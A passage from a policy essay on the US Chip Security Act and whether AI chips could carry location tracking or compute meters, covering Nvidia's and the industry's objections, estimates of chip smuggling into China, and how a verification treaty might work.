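If the law took effect in December 2026, an enhanced mechanism might not become compulsory until December 2030. That would give a chipmaker about enough time to develop a meter, but metering does not suit the bill's purpose well. A smuggled chip can perform as many operations as a legally sold one, so a FLOP total would not show whether a chip had been smuggled. The initial requirement also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the law is enacted, which rules out a meter that nobody has built.

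The text covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it would not put a mechanism on chips that American developers buy for data centres in the United States, where companies train many of the largest models.

It could still help with other parts of a metering system. Rehman points out that one section allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. A verifier would need much the same information for a registry of meters. The tampering reports could also show how often owners interfere with their chips.

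By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations said that the Act and two related bills had changed little. Eastland describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring and does not mention compute metering. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

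The choice between tracking and inventory monitoring could matter a great deal. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways of checking where chips are. One of them told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timed signals met all their criteria, and that inventory tools fell short on security. The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

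According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Chip Security Act would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced GPU to verify a licence before connecting. Reuters reported before the Act's introduction that he was preparing a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Licensing would require a meter if licences expired after a set amount of computation, but not if they only allowed or blocked a chip's use.

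Export rules could also encourage metering without requiring it. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for ideas on exempting chips from some controls if their hardware could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities. CNAS recommends conditional export licences of this kind, along with public research funding and common standards, to give chipmakers a commercial reason to add metering.

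### Industry objections

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a report by the news outlet Semafor in which former congressional staffers say Nvidia told them in 2025 that chipmakers could not meet a requirement to locate their chips. Nvidia reportedly said that locating chips would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could easily fake the results.

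By contrast, Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up in private, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). This is one lawmaker's recollection. Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

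The public evidence is consistent with Foster's story. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and says that working prototypes already run on H100s. The Fund also objects to the trade groups' demand that the technology be validated at global scale before the law takes effect, because that would require deploying it. Nvidia has since made its own location software compulsory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that locating chips is infeasible in principle. How well the software resists a skilled smuggler is still open to dispute.

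"We can do this" referred to locating a chip, which existing signing hardware and a network connection can largely do. None of this evidence concerns compute meters, so it does not prove that Nvidia could soon supply a secure FLOP counter.

Nvidia argues that built-in controls are undesirable, which is a separate question from whether they can be built. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that hardware switches for disabling GPUs would be permanent flaws and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper chip and contrasts such switches with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone-finding feature. Nvidia published the statement on 5 August 2025, about a week after the Chinese government summoned the company over American proposals for tracking chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia therefore had to reassure Chinese customers as well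 as persuade American lawmakers.

The argument is strong against a secret or remotely operated off-switch, since anyone who stole its key might be able to shut down hospitals and research centres along with AI laboratories. It is weaker against a meter that can only report a total, especially if the owner can read every message before it leaves the building. Nvidia's preference for features under the user's control would still rule out a secure meter, because a meter that its owner can switch off is no use to a verifier.

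The industry also objects on commercial grounds. Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and trade groups warn that customers would turn to Chinese competitors. A meter could provoke an even stronger reaction, since it would reveal to a foreign government how much computing the customer was doing.

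### Chips designed and made in China

American export rules would not put a meter in an accelerator that Huawei designs, SMIC manufactures and a Chinese company uses in China. Nvidia has an interest in stressing this gap. In a statement that Bot Mutiny quotes, it calls the known diversion of American chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with the domestic computing power China already has.

The drop may be fairly large. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation, together they could perform

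450,000 × 1.25 × 10²² ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year

or more than 500 runs at the EU threshold. The real figure depends on which chips they were, and the estimate itself is uncertain because most smuggling goes undetected. None of these chips has a secure meter, and their users have good reason to refuse new firmware.

Congress is mainly trying to slow Chinese chip production. The Match Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This might reduce the number of unmetered Chinese chips but would not put meters in any of them. Restricting Nvidia's sales also makes verification harder. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export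 controls* describes the argument that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. More of China's computing would then run on hardware that the United States cannot regulate.

The Chinese government would have to decide to meter those chips, most plausibly as part of a treaty that required the same of American chips. Each side would design its own circuits to a common specification and let the other take apart random samples. Chinese designers could add counters at 7 nm as easily as anyone else, but storage might need extra work because the antifuse memories that eMemory and Synopsys have proven at 7 and 5 nm are for TSMC's processes. A chip made by SMIC would need an equivalent. Inspectors would also need access to SMIC's factories, or at least a reliable count of the chips leaving them, to confirm that every accelerator had entered the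 registry.
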